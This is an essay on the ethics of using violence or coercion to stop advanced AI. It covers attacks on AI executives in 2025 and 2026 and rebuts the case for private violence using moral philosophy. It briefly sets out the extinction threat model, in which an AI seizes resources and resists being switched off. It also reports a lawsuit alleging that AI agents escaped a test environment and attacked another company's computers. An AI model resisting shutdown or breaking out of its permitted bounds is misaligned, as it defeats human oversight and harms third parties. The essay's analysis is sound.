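# Whether violence or coercion can be justified to halt the development of advanced AI

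## The question, the events behind it and the terms needed

Several companies are trying to build superintelligence, which is AI that far exceeds the best humans at virtually every mental task. Some researchers think it could kill everyone on Earth. Their warnings have raised the ethical question of whether this danger, if real, would justify force against the people and companies building it, and who would have the right to use that force.

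People who fear that advanced AI could cause human extinction argue from how it is built. Instead of writing out a modern AI system's goals, developers train it by adjusting a vast set of numbers until its behaviour scores well, and nobody can reliably tell from those numbers what the system will pursue in situations unlike its training. If a superintelligent system's goals conflicted with human survival, it would have reason to gather resources and to stop anyone from switching it off, since both help with almost any goal, and humans might be unable to prevent it. In May 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the neural networks behind today's AI, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton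 and Bengio, is among the best-known critics of the argument. Some critics doubt that intelligence alone gives a machine that much power, and others expect developers to find and fix dangerous behaviour as they go. The moral question is whether violence or coercion would be justified if the fear were correct, and what a person who sincerely holds it may do. Answering it does not require settling how likely the danger is.

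### The events, 2023 to 2026

The public argument about force began in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the earliest writers on the dangers of AI, thought the letter asked for too little. In an article for TIME, he called for an indefinite worldwide halt and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Critics read this as a call for violence. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant airstrikes by states enforcing an international agreement, and that he opposed attacks by individuals.

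Protest groups formed soon afterwards. Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023, and Holly Elmore leads a separate American organisation, PauseAI US. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) traces how a rival group emerged from PauseAI. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, both formerly involved in PauseAI, wanted to use illegal civil disobedience. PauseAI forbids lawbreaking, and Elmore says she expelled them. In 2024 they launched Stop AI, which protested at OpenAI's premises while professing nonviolence.

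In November 2025 Kirchner disappeared. According to Goldman, he had allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader during an internal dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. Callers told the San Francisco police that he had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and murder people, and the company told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place. At least one campaigner against AI risk also phoned AI companies to warn their security teams. Kirchner was still missing in mid-April 2026. Stop AI says it removed both founders in 2025.

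Two attacks took place within a week of each other in April 2026. Shortly after midnight on 6 April, someone fired 13 rounds into the home of Ron Gibson, a member of the Indianapolis city council who had supported a data centre in his district, and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Gibson's son was in the house, but nobody was injured. Police, who had not yet identified a suspect, told CBS News they believed it was "an isolated, targeted incident". Protect Martindale Brightwood, a neighbourhood group that opposed the data centre, condemned the shooting in a statement published by Mirror Indy (2026) and said it would not let violence define its movement.

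Early on 10 April a man threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set an exterior gate alight. Nobody was hurt. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. The federal complaint alleges that he told security staff there that he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. *Meet the man accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman* (Lozano and Oyekanmi, 2026) reports that federal prosecutors charged him with possessing an unregistered firearm and damaging property with explosives. He faces more serious charges from the state. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged with Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) also lists attempted arson and several explosives offences, and alleges that he meant to kill a man who lived in the house and anyone else inside.

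Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges in May, Rodriguez reported for the Associated Press. In Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*, his public defender, Diamond Ward, accuses prosecutors of "turning a vandalism case into an attempted murder" case and of exploiting a vulnerable young man's illness. On 8 July a judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August 2026 to decide whether the evidence is strong enough for a trial. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that Moreno-Gama has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which replaces prosecution with treatment, though Ward said the defence was not pursuing it for now. No court had yet ruled on whether the allegations were true.

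The most vocal organisations warning about AI condemned the attack at once. Anthony Aguirre, president of the Future of Life Institute, said the same day that violence and intimidation had "no place in the conversation about the future of AI". Other advocates of reducing AI risk denounced it on social media. PauseAI said the accused man had never held a role in the group, although he had joined its public forum about two years earlier and posted 34 messages there. It found no explicit call to violence in the messages but described one as ambiguous. Stop AI said he had once asked on its forum whether talk of violence would lead to a ban, was told firmly that it would, and did not post again.

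A group under suspicion has an interest in condemning violence, so its statements after an attack are weak evidence of what its members believe. If Stop AI's account of the forum exchange is accurate, the exchange is stronger evidence, because it took place months before the attack, when the group was not under suspicion. Elmore likewise points out that PauseAI's rules already prohibited violence.

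### What is known about motives, and what is guesswork

The evidence connecting the Altman attack to fear of extinction is fairly direct, though untested in court. According to the federal complaint, officers who arrested Moreno-Gama found a document on him that stated his opposition to AI and AI company executives and discussed a risk of human extinction. *Beyond Misuse*, an article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, also mentions online writings in which he warned that the race to build advanced AI would probably end in human extinction. If he wrote these things, the fear was part of his thinking. Ward, however, says that he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time. Both accounts can be true, since a person in psychosis may fixate on a fear that many healthy people share. Neither shows what he would have done if he had never heard of the danger.

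Much less is known about Indianapolis. The note mentions data centres but not extinction or AI. People oppose data centres for many reasons, including their use of electricity and water, and without a suspect any fuller account of the motive is a guess. The same caution applies to other incidents that commentators group with these. The Soufan Center (2026), a research organisation that studies political violence, describes a local official in Michigan who resigned in May over death threats while a disputed data centre was under construction. It also describes a plot to kill senior American officials, which the authorities disrupted in June. The grievances behind that plot included data centres' use of water but went well beyond it. In France, an anarchist cell set fire to the construction site of an AI data centre in November 2025. Lubrano (2026), a scholar of anti-technology extremism at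 the University of Bath, places that arson in a tradition decades older than the current alarm about superintelligence.

Explanations of why such attacks happen are even more speculative, and they conflict. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, an independent researcher and longtime critic of the protest groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young followers even when nobody calls for violence. The headline of Combs (2026), *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, puts part of the responsibility on the technology's promoters, whose talk of AI as inevitable and disruptive can create a sense of desperation. *Beyond Misuse* proposes a structural explanation, in which AI spreads decisions across so many people and machines that those it harms can't find anyone who decided to harm them, and some may turn their anger on whoever is most visible. The article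 presents this as a theory built on historical analogies and does not test it against data. It also warns against treating scepticism about AI as a mark of extremism, partly because closing off lawful ways to object could make violence more likely. Lubrano, also speaking to Goldman, similarly distinguished groups that want regulation or a pause from those that want to destroy technology violently.

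None of these accounts is based on evidence about what motivated the attackers. Even proof of their motives wouldn't settle whether violence can be justified, since someone can do wrong while acting on a true belief, and an unbalanced person can make an argument that deserves a reply. Some commentators go further and say that anyone who believes the extinction warnings ought, by their own logic, to favour violence. That claim is about what the belief implies, so evidence about the attackers can't confirm or refute it.

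### Force, violence, coercion and threats

Arguments on this subject often go wrong because one speaker says "violence" and another hears something wider or narrower.

*Force* is physical power used against people or property, whether or not its use is lawful or justified. A doorman uses force when he takes a drunken customer by the arm and walks him out of a bar.

*Violence* is force that injures people or destroys property. Everyone would call a punch in the face violence, but people disagree about whether throwing a brick through an empty shop's window counts. Those who restrict the word to injuries say that hurting people is morally worse and needs a separate term. Those who include property reply that damaging buildings often puts people at risk and tends to escalate. Stop AI uses the wider sense in its commitment to nonviolence. Both senses are common, so the claim that "violence is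 wrong" is unclear unless the speaker says which one they mean.

*Coercion* is getting someone to act by threatening to make them worse off if they refuse. A city that fines drivers for parking on a crossing coerces them without using physical force. All laws backed by penalties are coercive in this sense, and most people accept many of them. Calling a policy coercive therefore doesn't settle whether it is justified. The coercion may be fair or unfair, and whoever imposes it may or may not have the authority to do so.

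*Threat* has two meanings that are easy to confuse. It can mean a declaration that one will do harm, usually on some condition, as when a neighbour says he will slash your tyres if you park outside his house again. It can also mean a source of danger, with or without any intent, as when a loose roof tile is a threat to people walking below. Philosophers who discuss the right to defend oneself against a threat generally mean a danger, as do people who call AI a threat to humanity. In the charge of attempted criminal threats against the accused man in San Francisco, the word means a declaration.

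### Two ways of judging an act

Much of the disagreement about force comes from two families of moral theory.

*Consequentialism* is the view that whether an act is right depends only on its results. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for lunch, and on the way you find an injured cyclist who needs a lift to hospital. A consequentialist compares what will happen if you stop with what will happen if you drive on. Breaking the promise matters only because of its effects, such as your friend's disappointment and the damage to her trust in you. Those effects can be large, and a careful consequentialist counts distant effects as well as immediate ones.

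*Deontology* is the view that some acts are wrong even when they would produce better results. Suppose you suspect that your flatmate is unhappy and that reading her diary would show you how to help. A deontologist may hold that you should leave the diary shut, even if reading it would do more good than harm, because it is hers and she has not agreed. Deontologists still consider results, and most would drive an injured cyclist to hospital, but they deny that good results are always enough to justify an act.

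Consequentialists and deontologists can agree about an act for different reasons. A consequentialist may oppose firebombing an executive's home because it would fail or lead to something worse, and would have to reconsider if the facts changed. A deontologist may oppose it because the executive has a right not to be killed, an objection that better evidence that the attack would work would not by itself remove. The difference matters in practice when the danger is extinction, because a theory that counts only results seems to allow a large enough danger to outweigh almost anything.

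### Four cases

"Force to stop AI" covers acts that differ in who performs them, by what authority, and upon whom. The table separates four.

| Case | Who acts | What they do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private attacks on people | A person or group without public authority | Injure or kill people, or try to | The attempted murders that prosecutors allege in San Francisco |
| Private obstruction or property damage | A person or group without public authority | Block work or damage things, without aiming to hurt anyone | A blockade of a company's entrance; arson at an unoccupied building site |
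| A state enforcing its own law | Police, regulators and courts | Compel people within the state's territory to obey known rules | A court order to stop unsafe testing, with penalties for defiance |
| A state using force against another state | A government and its armed forces | Attack or disable something in another country | The airstrike in Yudkowsky's TIME article |

Lawful force is force that public authorities apply under known rules that people are able to obey. Domestic enforcement is the plainest example, and it usually begins with legal documents. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state sues OpenAI over an incident in July 2026. It alleges that AI agents running on the company's experimental models escaped a test environment and attacked the computers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts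 AI software. The suit asks a court for penalties and an injunction, which is an order that requires a party to do something or to stop. These measures are coercive even without physical force, which is reserved for a defendant who refuses to pay or obey. OpenAI can answer the allegations before a judge and appeal if it loses, while a man asleep in his house has no such chance to respond before a firebomb lands outside.

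The boundaries between the cases are not always sharp. Private obstruction runs from sitting in a doorway to burning down a building, and a fire set to destroy property may kill a night watchman. The San Francisco prosecution is partly a dispute over such a boundary. The fire burned a gate, and the defence speaks of vandalism, but the District Attorney charges attempted murder because she alleges that the man who threw the device meant to kill the people inside. The Indianapolis gunman hit only a building, but he put lives at risk by firing into a home where a family was sleeping, whatever he hoped to hit.

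## Does believing that AI could kill everyone commit a person to violence?

In the days after the attack on Altman's home, critics of the AI-risk movement confronted its members with an argument that had circulated since Yudkowsky's TIME article. If a man is about to kill your family, you may use force to stop him. People who warn about superintelligence say that the companies building it are on course to kill every family on Earth. The critics concluded that these people must either endorse violence against the companies or admit that they don't believe their own warnings.

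Dossier's *AI Doomers Built a Radical Ideology*, a newsletter article written after the attack, ties the argument to utilitarianism, the form of consequentialism that judges acts by the total well-being they produce. It contends that with extinction at stake, utilitarianism leaves believers "no logical ceiling on justified action". The article grants that the movement's condemnations of violence seem sincere, but objects that they leave open what a believer should do if petitions, protests and legislation all fail.

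Some critics argue that because the belief that AI could kill everyone leads to violence, it must be false, or at least too dangerous to voice. Others accuse believers of cowardice or pretence, arguing that people who truly expected extinction would do more than write posts and lobby politicians.

It is a fallacy to argue that the belief must be false because it would commit people to violence. Whether a superintelligent system would kill everyone depends on how such systems work, not on whether someone might cite the danger to excuse arson. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky (2026) mocks the inference by imagining laws of physics that prevent any situation that could serve as an argument for violence. Critics who accuse believers of cowardice don't make this mistake. They infer what people believe from what they do, which is often reasonable. We would doubt a man who said his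 house was on fire but stayed in his chair. But a lack of violence is evidence against someone's sincerity only if the belief calls for violence.

### The five premises

The danger alone doesn't get anyone to an attack. The argument also relies on premises that its users seldom state. In full, they are:

1. The danger is real and likely.
2. The act would reduce it.
3. No better means exists.
4. The targets have lost their protection against being harmed, or the moral constraint against harming them gives way.
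5. A private person may decide all this and act on it.

The argument needs all five premises. Someone who is sure that AI could kill everyone can still think that an attack would change nothing, that a treaty has a better chance, that an engineer asleep at home has not lost his right to life, or that only courts and governments may decide when force is due. Each of these views is consistent with her belief about AI and gives her a reason to refuse violence. To show that she is inconsistent, a critic has to show that she accepts the other four premises, not just that the critic finds them plausible.

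A debate in April 2026 showed how easily the last premise is overlooked. In *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, Liron Shapira, who puts the chance that AI ruins the future at roughly 50%, questioned John Alioto, an AI engineer who considers the TIME article a call for violence. Shapira raised an argument by Sarah Haider, who he believes is arguing in good faith, that anyone with an estimate that high would naturally call for violence or at least condone it. Alioto said the argument was valid. When Shapira explained that he meant attacks like the one on Altman's home, Alioto rejected the implication outright. They had spent most of an hour discussing airstrikes by states, and because the word "violence" covers both, Alioto's agreement about airstrikes had seemed to extend to such attacks.

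Critics can fairly reply that a high estimate of the danger makes the other premises harder to reject, even though it doesn't prove them. If extinction is close, there is less time for lawful means to work. If the builders know the risk and carry on, it is harder to call them bystanders. And if everyone is about to die, waiting for a slow or captured government to decide can look hard to justify. A believer should therefore explain why she rejects at least one premise, and "the stakes are too high for violence" doesn't explain that.

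### Why high stakes do not settle the matter

Yudkowsky argues that even if AI could kill everyone, attacking AI companies wouldn't prevent it. Many people assume otherwise, reasoning that if the alternative is extinction, anything with a chance of helping is worth trying. He compares the situation to that of a parent whose child may have terminal cancer. However sure the parent is of the diagnosis, it gives them no reason to kill puppies, because killing puppies doesn't cure cancer. He thinks attacks on AI companies would also fail, since others would replace any executive, researcher or company that an attacker removed.

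A commenter on the forum LessWrong found the analogy too loose, because puppies have nothing to do with cancer, whereas an attacker presumably thinks his target is helping to cause the danger. The commenter suggested instead a crusader against cancer who bombs nuclear power plants. That version is fairer to the attacker because he has a reason for linking his target to the harm, whether or not the reason is correct.

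An attack might also make things worse. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* suggests that frightened leaders would speed up deployment and that companies would cite security to cancel outside audits. So a person who judges only by results has to weigh the chance of helping against the chance of harming. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has a 1% chance of cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point, a 30% chance of raising it by a tenth of a point, and otherwise no effect. The expected reduction is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01 points and the expected increase is 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.03 points, so on average the attack raises the risk by 0.02 points.

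Other estimates give other answers:

| Chance of cutting the risk by 1 point | Chance of raising it by 0.1 point | Expected change in the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30% | up 0.02 points |
| 3% | 30% | none |
| 5% | 30% | down 0.02 points |
| 1% | 5% | down 0.005 points |

Whether an attack does more good than harm depends on whether its chance of success is nearer 1% or 5%, and nobody can estimate the effect of a political attack that precisely. If eight billion people would die, a rise of 0.02 percentage points in the risk amounts to 1.6 million expected deaths. Counting future generations might multiply that figure by a thousand, but it would multiply the expected benefit by the same factor, so higher stakes would make an attack that was harmful on balance more harmful.

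The critics are right that high stakes matter once the estimate favours the act, because they then outweigh every ordinary harm, including the death of the person attacked. In the table's third row, a strict consequentialist would weigh 1.6 million expected lives against one. *Dossier*'s remark about a missing ceiling is accurate for someone who counts only results and trusts the estimate, but such a person wouldn't necessarily reach that estimate.

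Despair also affects whether violence seems worth the risk. If extinction were completely certain, no act could make it more likely, so the risk of making things worse would no longer count against violence. Few believers are that certain. Shapira gives a range of 10% to 90%, and even at 90% violence could reduce the remaining 10% chance of avoiding extinction. But some come close. A self-described sympathiser who commented on *Terrorism is bad actually*, an essay on the Nablatheta newsletter, asked readers to suppose that international cooperation was hopeless and the danger imminent. Violence might then give one's family "a month or two of normalcy" even if it did nothing in the long run.

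That is a harder case than the puppies, because the attack would only need to cause a delay. It still assumes that an attack would cause that delay, and that someone can know cooperation is hopeless before it has failed. The attacker would also be injuring or killing somebody to gain a few weeks, which is a much weaker justification than saving the species. Still, the objection to killing for those weeks is mainly moral, and it can't be derived from an argument about whether violence works.

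### Is the refusal strategic or moral?

Critics have seized on this gap. If believers refuse violence because it would fail, they say, then believers would accept it if it worked.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who thinks extinction is likely, rejects this inference in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*. He holds that violence is immoral and ineffective, and that it would be immoral even if it worked. He says people dwell on its ineffectiveness because that isn't obvious, while nearly everyone already agrees that it is wrong. He also objects to assuming that people would support violence if it worked just because they haven't said otherwise. In ordinary life, nobody has to declare that they wouldn't commit murder even if it benefited them. Yudkowsky says he leads with the practical argument because a moral appeal would leave some readers unconvinced, while "it would not work" is an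 answer for all of them.

Both replies explain why someone with moral objections might talk mostly about strategy, but they don't say what those objections are, and several of Yudkowsky's readers noticed. One, who was "a bit confused and dissatisfied", wrote that when people asked Yudkowsky whether terrorism would be worth it if it were practical, he denied saying so and linked to an essay on why ends don't justify means among humans. The reader suspected that ordinary morality holds in extreme situations because that is when people most need to trust one another, but wasn't confident of this. Another asked what should happen when the law refuses to act, and whether any principle makes violence by private people always wrong.

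Denying that violence would work is enough to defeat the charge of inconsistency, because it denies a premise the argument needs. But the readers are right that this reply has a limit. Someone who becomes convinced that a particular attack would work needs a reason to reject the fourth or fifth premise.

Even people who care mainly about results can have reasons to reject violence. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Deontological Bars?*, the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a brilliant forecaster who correctly sees that assassinating a bad leader would turn out well. Far more people believe they can forecast this well than actually can, so the forecaster should suspect self-deception, or at least see that the only stable rule is one under which nobody acts on such a forecast. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Why is violence against AI labs a taboo?* says that people who think their case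 is an exception are nearly always wrong. This argument against letting private individuals decide applies even when the danger is real and the plan might work.

### The charge of cowardice

Some critics offer no philosophical argument. Mowshowitz collects posts that call believers cowards, and one that tells a campaigner to go and bomb a data centre if stopping AI matters so much. He describes this as a trap, in which critics treat a believer who endorses violence as a menace whom others must stop and dismiss one who refuses as a fraud.

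Violence is a poor test of sincerity on other subjects. Most people who think that abortion kills a child have never attacked a clinic, and few observers conclude that they are lying. A small number have bombed clinics, and *You can't trust violence*, an essay by a campaigner against AI risk, points out that they justified it as preventing murder. Yudkowsky gives the example of people after 1945 who expected the spread of nuclear weapons to lead to a catastrophic war. Instead of attacking the owners of uranium mines to prove that they meant it, they built an international system to limit the spread, because they thought the problem lay in the incentives of states.

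Believers' statements over the years are better evidence of whether they are sincere. The charge of insincerity returned when an Anthropic researcher resigned and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Some readers took this for a publicity campaign or an attempt to raise share prices. Sean Goedecke, in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, replies that Yudkowsky was publishing the same warning by 2008, when there was no AI boom to promote. Goedecke is unsure about the danger, which makes him a more useful witness than a campaigner. The long record is good evidence that the movement's early writers were sincere, but weaker evidence about anyone who adopted the language recently.

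Goedecke also explains why someone with this fear might work for an AI company. A researcher who believes that somebody will build superintelligence regardless, and that the first system could block all the others, may think it vital that careful people build it first. Campaigners for a halt think this reasoning is disastrous. People who agree about the danger can therefore end up working at a laboratory or protesting outside it, depending on what they think would help.

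Yudkowsky suspects that some of the taunts are meant to provoke violence. He argues that people taunt an opponent into a fight when they expect to gain from it, so the taunts are a sign that violence would hurt the cause of those who fear extinction. That may be true of some taunts, but motives are hard to read from short posts, and a commenter pointed out that one post Yudkowsky had quoted was a joke making the same point he was.

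### Whether stating the danger amounts to incitement

Even if believing that AI could kill everyone doesn't commit a person to violence, stating that belief might still lead some people to it. Incitement in the strict sense means urging others to commit a crime. Since the Supreme Court's 1969 decision in Brandenburg v. Ohio, the U.S. government may punish advocacy only when it is directed at producing imminent lawless action and likely to produce it. A prediction that superintelligence would kill everyone falls far short of that standard.

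The dispute is really about a looser charge that some call "stochastic terrorism", meaning speech that makes an attack more likely, though nobody can say by whom. Mowshowitz quotes a commentator who said that people promoting the idea of AI ending humanity were contributing to the violence and had to stop. RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026) treats "AI doomers" as a group whose conviction has led them to attack. Critics of the concept answer that no evidence could refute such a charge, so anyone can use it against speech they dislike.

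In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* (2026), Jordyn Abrams, who studies extremism at George Washington University, argues that people who think the end is near tolerate more risk and become more willing to support or commit extreme acts. She wants companies to describe the dangers openly but in sober, factual terms. Her evidence is mostly analogy with groups such as the Islamic State and the far right. She also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans said they were living in the end times. Hardly any of them have attacked anyone, so while apocalyptic belief may well contribute to some attacks, it can't be the main thing that separates attackers from everyone else.

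Abrams also observes that AI executives have been among the leading sources of such talk. A rule against frightening predictions would therefore have to cover the industry as well as its critics. When Altman asked for calmer language after the attack, Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* asked who had inflamed the debate in the first place. Gizmodo's *The AI Doomers Who Are Playing With Fire* sets complaints about "doomers" from OpenAI's Chris Lehane beside Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world but would produce great companies in the meantime.

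If the danger is real, people must be able to discuss it to prevent it. Yudkowsky argues that a society shouldn't let the possible reaction of one disturbed person decide what everyone else may say. But believing a warning is true doesn't excuse every way of giving it. *You can't trust violence* defends the movement by calling the unacceptable risk from AI "simply a fact", and a commenter objected that dangerous ideologies also regard their core beliefs as facts.

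Mowshowitz tries to separate acceptable from unacceptable rhetoric by its content. He accepts "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" from a speaker who believes it, because it describes cause and effect. He wants people to stop calling AI developers murderers or evil, and to stop saying after an attack that the companies brought it on themselves. Others in the movement disagree. *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people working in the AGI industry* argues that nobody will take the warnings seriously unless the people giving them also condemn those doing the work. This resembles the critics' argument about sincerity, except that believers would prove their sincerity through social punishment.

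One of Mowshowitz's readers doubted that he could separate a claim about what AI developers will cause from a claim about their guilt, since drunk drivers go to prison for deaths they didn't intend but could have foreseen. The reader is partly right, because anyone who accepts the prediction and thinks the developers can foresee the result has grounds to blame them. But a drunk driver goes to prison after a trial, and his guilt doesn't give a passer-by permission to set fire to his house.

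## Side constraints: why good results may not justify violence

Premise 4 of the argument for violence assumes that people have some protection against attack, and that an attacker needs a reason why that protection no longer holds. Deontologists have tried to explain where the protection comes from and why good results may not override it.

### Rights as goals and rights as limits

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick describes two ways a moral theory can treat rights. It can make them part of the goal, so that the right act is the one that leaves the smallest total of violations, weighted by seriousness. Nozick calls this a "utilitarianism of rights" because it adds up rights violations the way utilitarians add up happiness. Alternatively, a theory can treat rights as limits on what anyone may do in pursuit of a goal. Nozick defends this second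 view and calls such limits *side constraints*. Under it, you may pursue any ends you like, but only through acts that respect other people's rights.

The two views give different answers when violating one person's rights would prevent worse violations by others. Nozick imagines a mob, enraged by a crime, that is killing and burning its way through part of a town. Someone could help to calm the mob by punishing a man he knows to be innocent. If rights are a goal, he should do it, since one unjust punishment is a smaller violation than a string of murders. If rights are side constraints, he may not, because they limit what he may do to the innocent man however badly the mob behaves. Similarly, a person who thinks AI companies are about to violate everyone's right to life might present an attack on them as a defence of rights. That argument treats rights as a goal, so someone who cares deeply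 about rights but sees them as side constraints can reject it.

Nozick prefers limits because people are separate from one another. A man who goes to the dentist accepts some pain now to avoid more pain later, and he is the one who benefits. A society that makes some of its members bear losses for the rest is different, because there is no larger being that suffers the loss and then enjoys the gain. One person loses "the only life he has", and other people benefit. Nozick concludes that nobody may sacrifice one of us for the others.

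*Side constraints, Lockean individual rights, and the moral basis of libertarianism* (2011) objects that Nozick's discussion slides from "to some extent" to "entirely". The objection is persuasive here because the separateness of persons is a good reason to deny that many small benefits can add up to a justification for killing someone, but it does not clearly show that no benefit could ever be large enough. In a footnote, Nozick hoped to avoid deciding whether constraints may be violated to prevent "catastrophic moral horror".

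He traces his constraints to Immanuel Kant, the eighteenth-century German philosopher, who wrote in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* that we must treat humanity "always at the same time as end and never merely as means". Kant says "merely" because people often use one another without doing wrong, as when a passenger uses a bus driver to get across town. His example of wrongful use is a man who borrows money on a promise to repay it that he knows he won't keep. The lender can't agree to this, because the borrower has hidden his intention. Kant thinks the wrong is even plainer when someone attacks another person's freedom or property. He adds that a person has dignity and so, unlike a thing with a price, can't be replaced by something of equal value.

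Philosophers disagree about when using someone counts as using them *merely* as a means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Treating Persons as Means* discusses accounts based on whether the victim could consent and accounts based on whether the victim could share the agent's end. For the second kind, the end that matters is the agent's more immediate one. A lender may share a false promiser's ultimate aim, such as curing cancer, but the promiser still cheats him, because the immediate end is to get his money without repaying it. Similarly, an AI executive may well share an attacker's ultimate aim of keeping humanity alive, since the heads of three leading companies signed the 2023 statement on extinction, but the attacker's immediate end is to frighten the industry by hurting him.

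### The surgeon, the switch and the footbridge

Philosophers test these principles on invented cases in which one death would save five people. The American moral philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson wrote the best-known versions, building on earlier ones by the British philosopher Philippa Foot.

A surgeon has five patients who will die today without transplants. A healthy young man with the right blood type comes in for a check-up. The surgeon asks for his organs and he declines, but she could kill him and save all five.

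A runaway trolley is heading for five workmen who can't get off the track. A bystander can throw a switch that sends the trolley down a side track, where it will kill one workman.

The same trolley is heading for the same five men, but there is no switch. A bystander on a footbridge could stop it by pushing a very heavy man into its path, which would kill him.

Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, reports that everyone she asked thought the surgeon must not operate and the bystander must not push the man. Most people nevertheless think throwing the switch is permissible. The number of deaths is the same in each case, so if these judgements are sound, something else must explain the difference. Philosophers have proposed three main distinctions to explain it.

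### Doing harm and allowing it

Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, argued that our duty not to injure people is stricter than our duty to help them. Letting people abroad starve is wrong, but sending them poisoned food is worse. Foot compared the driver of a runaway tram, who must hit either five people or one, with a judge who can stop a deadly riot only by having an innocent man executed. The driver will injure someone whatever he does, so he should injure as few people as he can. The judge can avoid injuring anyone, and if he ordered the execution he would be injuring one person to help others. Foot held that the duty not to injure people is also stricter than the duty to stop others from injuring them.

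Someone considering an attack on an AI developer is in the judge's position. If they attack, they injure people themselves. If they refrain and the warnings turn out to be true, they will have failed to prevent a catastrophe that others caused. Foot calls the duty to prevent injury by others "a very strict duty indeed", and says that a parent who lets a child starve may be guilty of murder. On her view, someone who believes the warnings may be obliged to do a great deal to prevent the catastrophe, but it doesn't follow that they may kill to prevent it.

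The distinction can't explain everything, because the bystander who throws the switch kills a man he could have left alone. Thomson argues that he may do so because he saves the five by redirecting something that already threatens people, and because turning a trolley doesn't in itself violate anyone's rights. Pushing a man off a bridge does violate his rights, even if he lands unhurt. Foot's hospital case helps to show why redirection matters. Doctors could save five patients by making a gas, but this would release deadly fumes into the room of a sixth patient who can't be moved. Foot and Thomson both think the doctors may not make the gas. The doctors would be creating a new danger for the sixth patient rather than redirecting an existing one.

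An attack on a developer also creates a new danger. A person who starts a fire exposes people to a threat that wouldn't otherwise have existed, rather than redirecting the threat from AI away from eight billion people and towards one. Approving of throwing the switch is therefore no reason to approve of the attack. Thomson later decided that the bystander may not throw the switch, though *Thomson's Trolley Problem* argues that she was wrong to change her mind. If her later view was correct, the constraint on killing is even stricter than most people suppose.

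### Intending harm and foreseeing it

According to the doctrine of double effect, which comes from Catholic moral theology, a harm that would be wrong to intend is sometimes permissible as a side effect. In the standard example, one bomber pilot kills civilians to break the enemy's morale, while another bombs a military target knowing that civilians nearby will die. Even if both kill the same number, defenders of the doctrine condemn the first pilot and may excuse the second.

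Foot, who eventually rejected the doctrine of double effect, illustrated the difference between intending a death and merely foreseeing it. If the man on the side track clings to the tunnel wall and the tram misses him, the driver doesn't climb down and kill him with a crowbar. The judge needs his victim dead, so if the hanging fails, he must find another way to kill him. An attacker who means to kill a researcher is like the judge, because the plan fails if the researcher escapes. Someone who destroys a building she believes is empty would be relieved to learn that the watchman had gone home.

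Not intending harm isn't enough to justify causing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* explains that the good result must be weighty enough to offset the harm, and that plausible versions of the doctrine also require people to minimise the harm and look for less harmful alternatives. The political philosopher Michael Walzer adds that they must be willing to accept extra risk to spare others. A saboteur who knowingly endangers a night watchman has to meet all these conditions, even if she wishes him no harm.

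It can also be hard to say what someone intends. Foot describes cavers with dynamite who are trapped by rising water behind a heavy man stuck in the only exit. If they blew him up, it would be absurd for them to claim that they meant only to blow him into small pieces and merely foresaw his death. But there is no agreed account of how close a harm must be to someone's plan to count as part of it. Experiments by the philosopher Joshua Knobe also show that people are more likely to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. Observers who condemn an attack may therefore be too quick to conclude that the attacker meant to kill. The two sides in the San Francisco case disagree about whether there was an intent to kill, and disgust at the act is not evidence of that intent.

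### Harming someone as a means

Thomson tests whether an agent needs the victim by asking whether the agent could still have saved the five if the victim had vanished just before the agent acted. The surgeon could not have saved them without the young man, and the person on the footbridge fails the test too. The bystander at the switch could still have saved the five, because the rescue doesn't require the workman, who is on the side track only by bad luck.

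An attack meant to frighten other developers clearly fails the test. The attacker needs to hurt someone, because he is relying on the injury to frighten the others. If the target had vanished beforehand, he would have to find another. He uses a person's body and fear to send a message to third parties, much as the first bomber uses civilians.

An attack meant to remove someone whose skills a project depends on is a different case, because the attacker would already have what he wanted if that person had vanished beforehand. *Treating Persons as Means* describes a harmless parallel, in which an usher pushes a concertgoer aside to reach a child who is about to fall from a balcony. Some philosophers say that the usher treats the concertgoer as an obstacle and doesn't use her. A ban on using people may therefore fail to cover a killing whose only purpose is to get someone out of the way. Such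 a killing is still intentional, and it still violates the victim's right to life unless he has lost that right, but the objection then depends on the right rather than on the idea of use.

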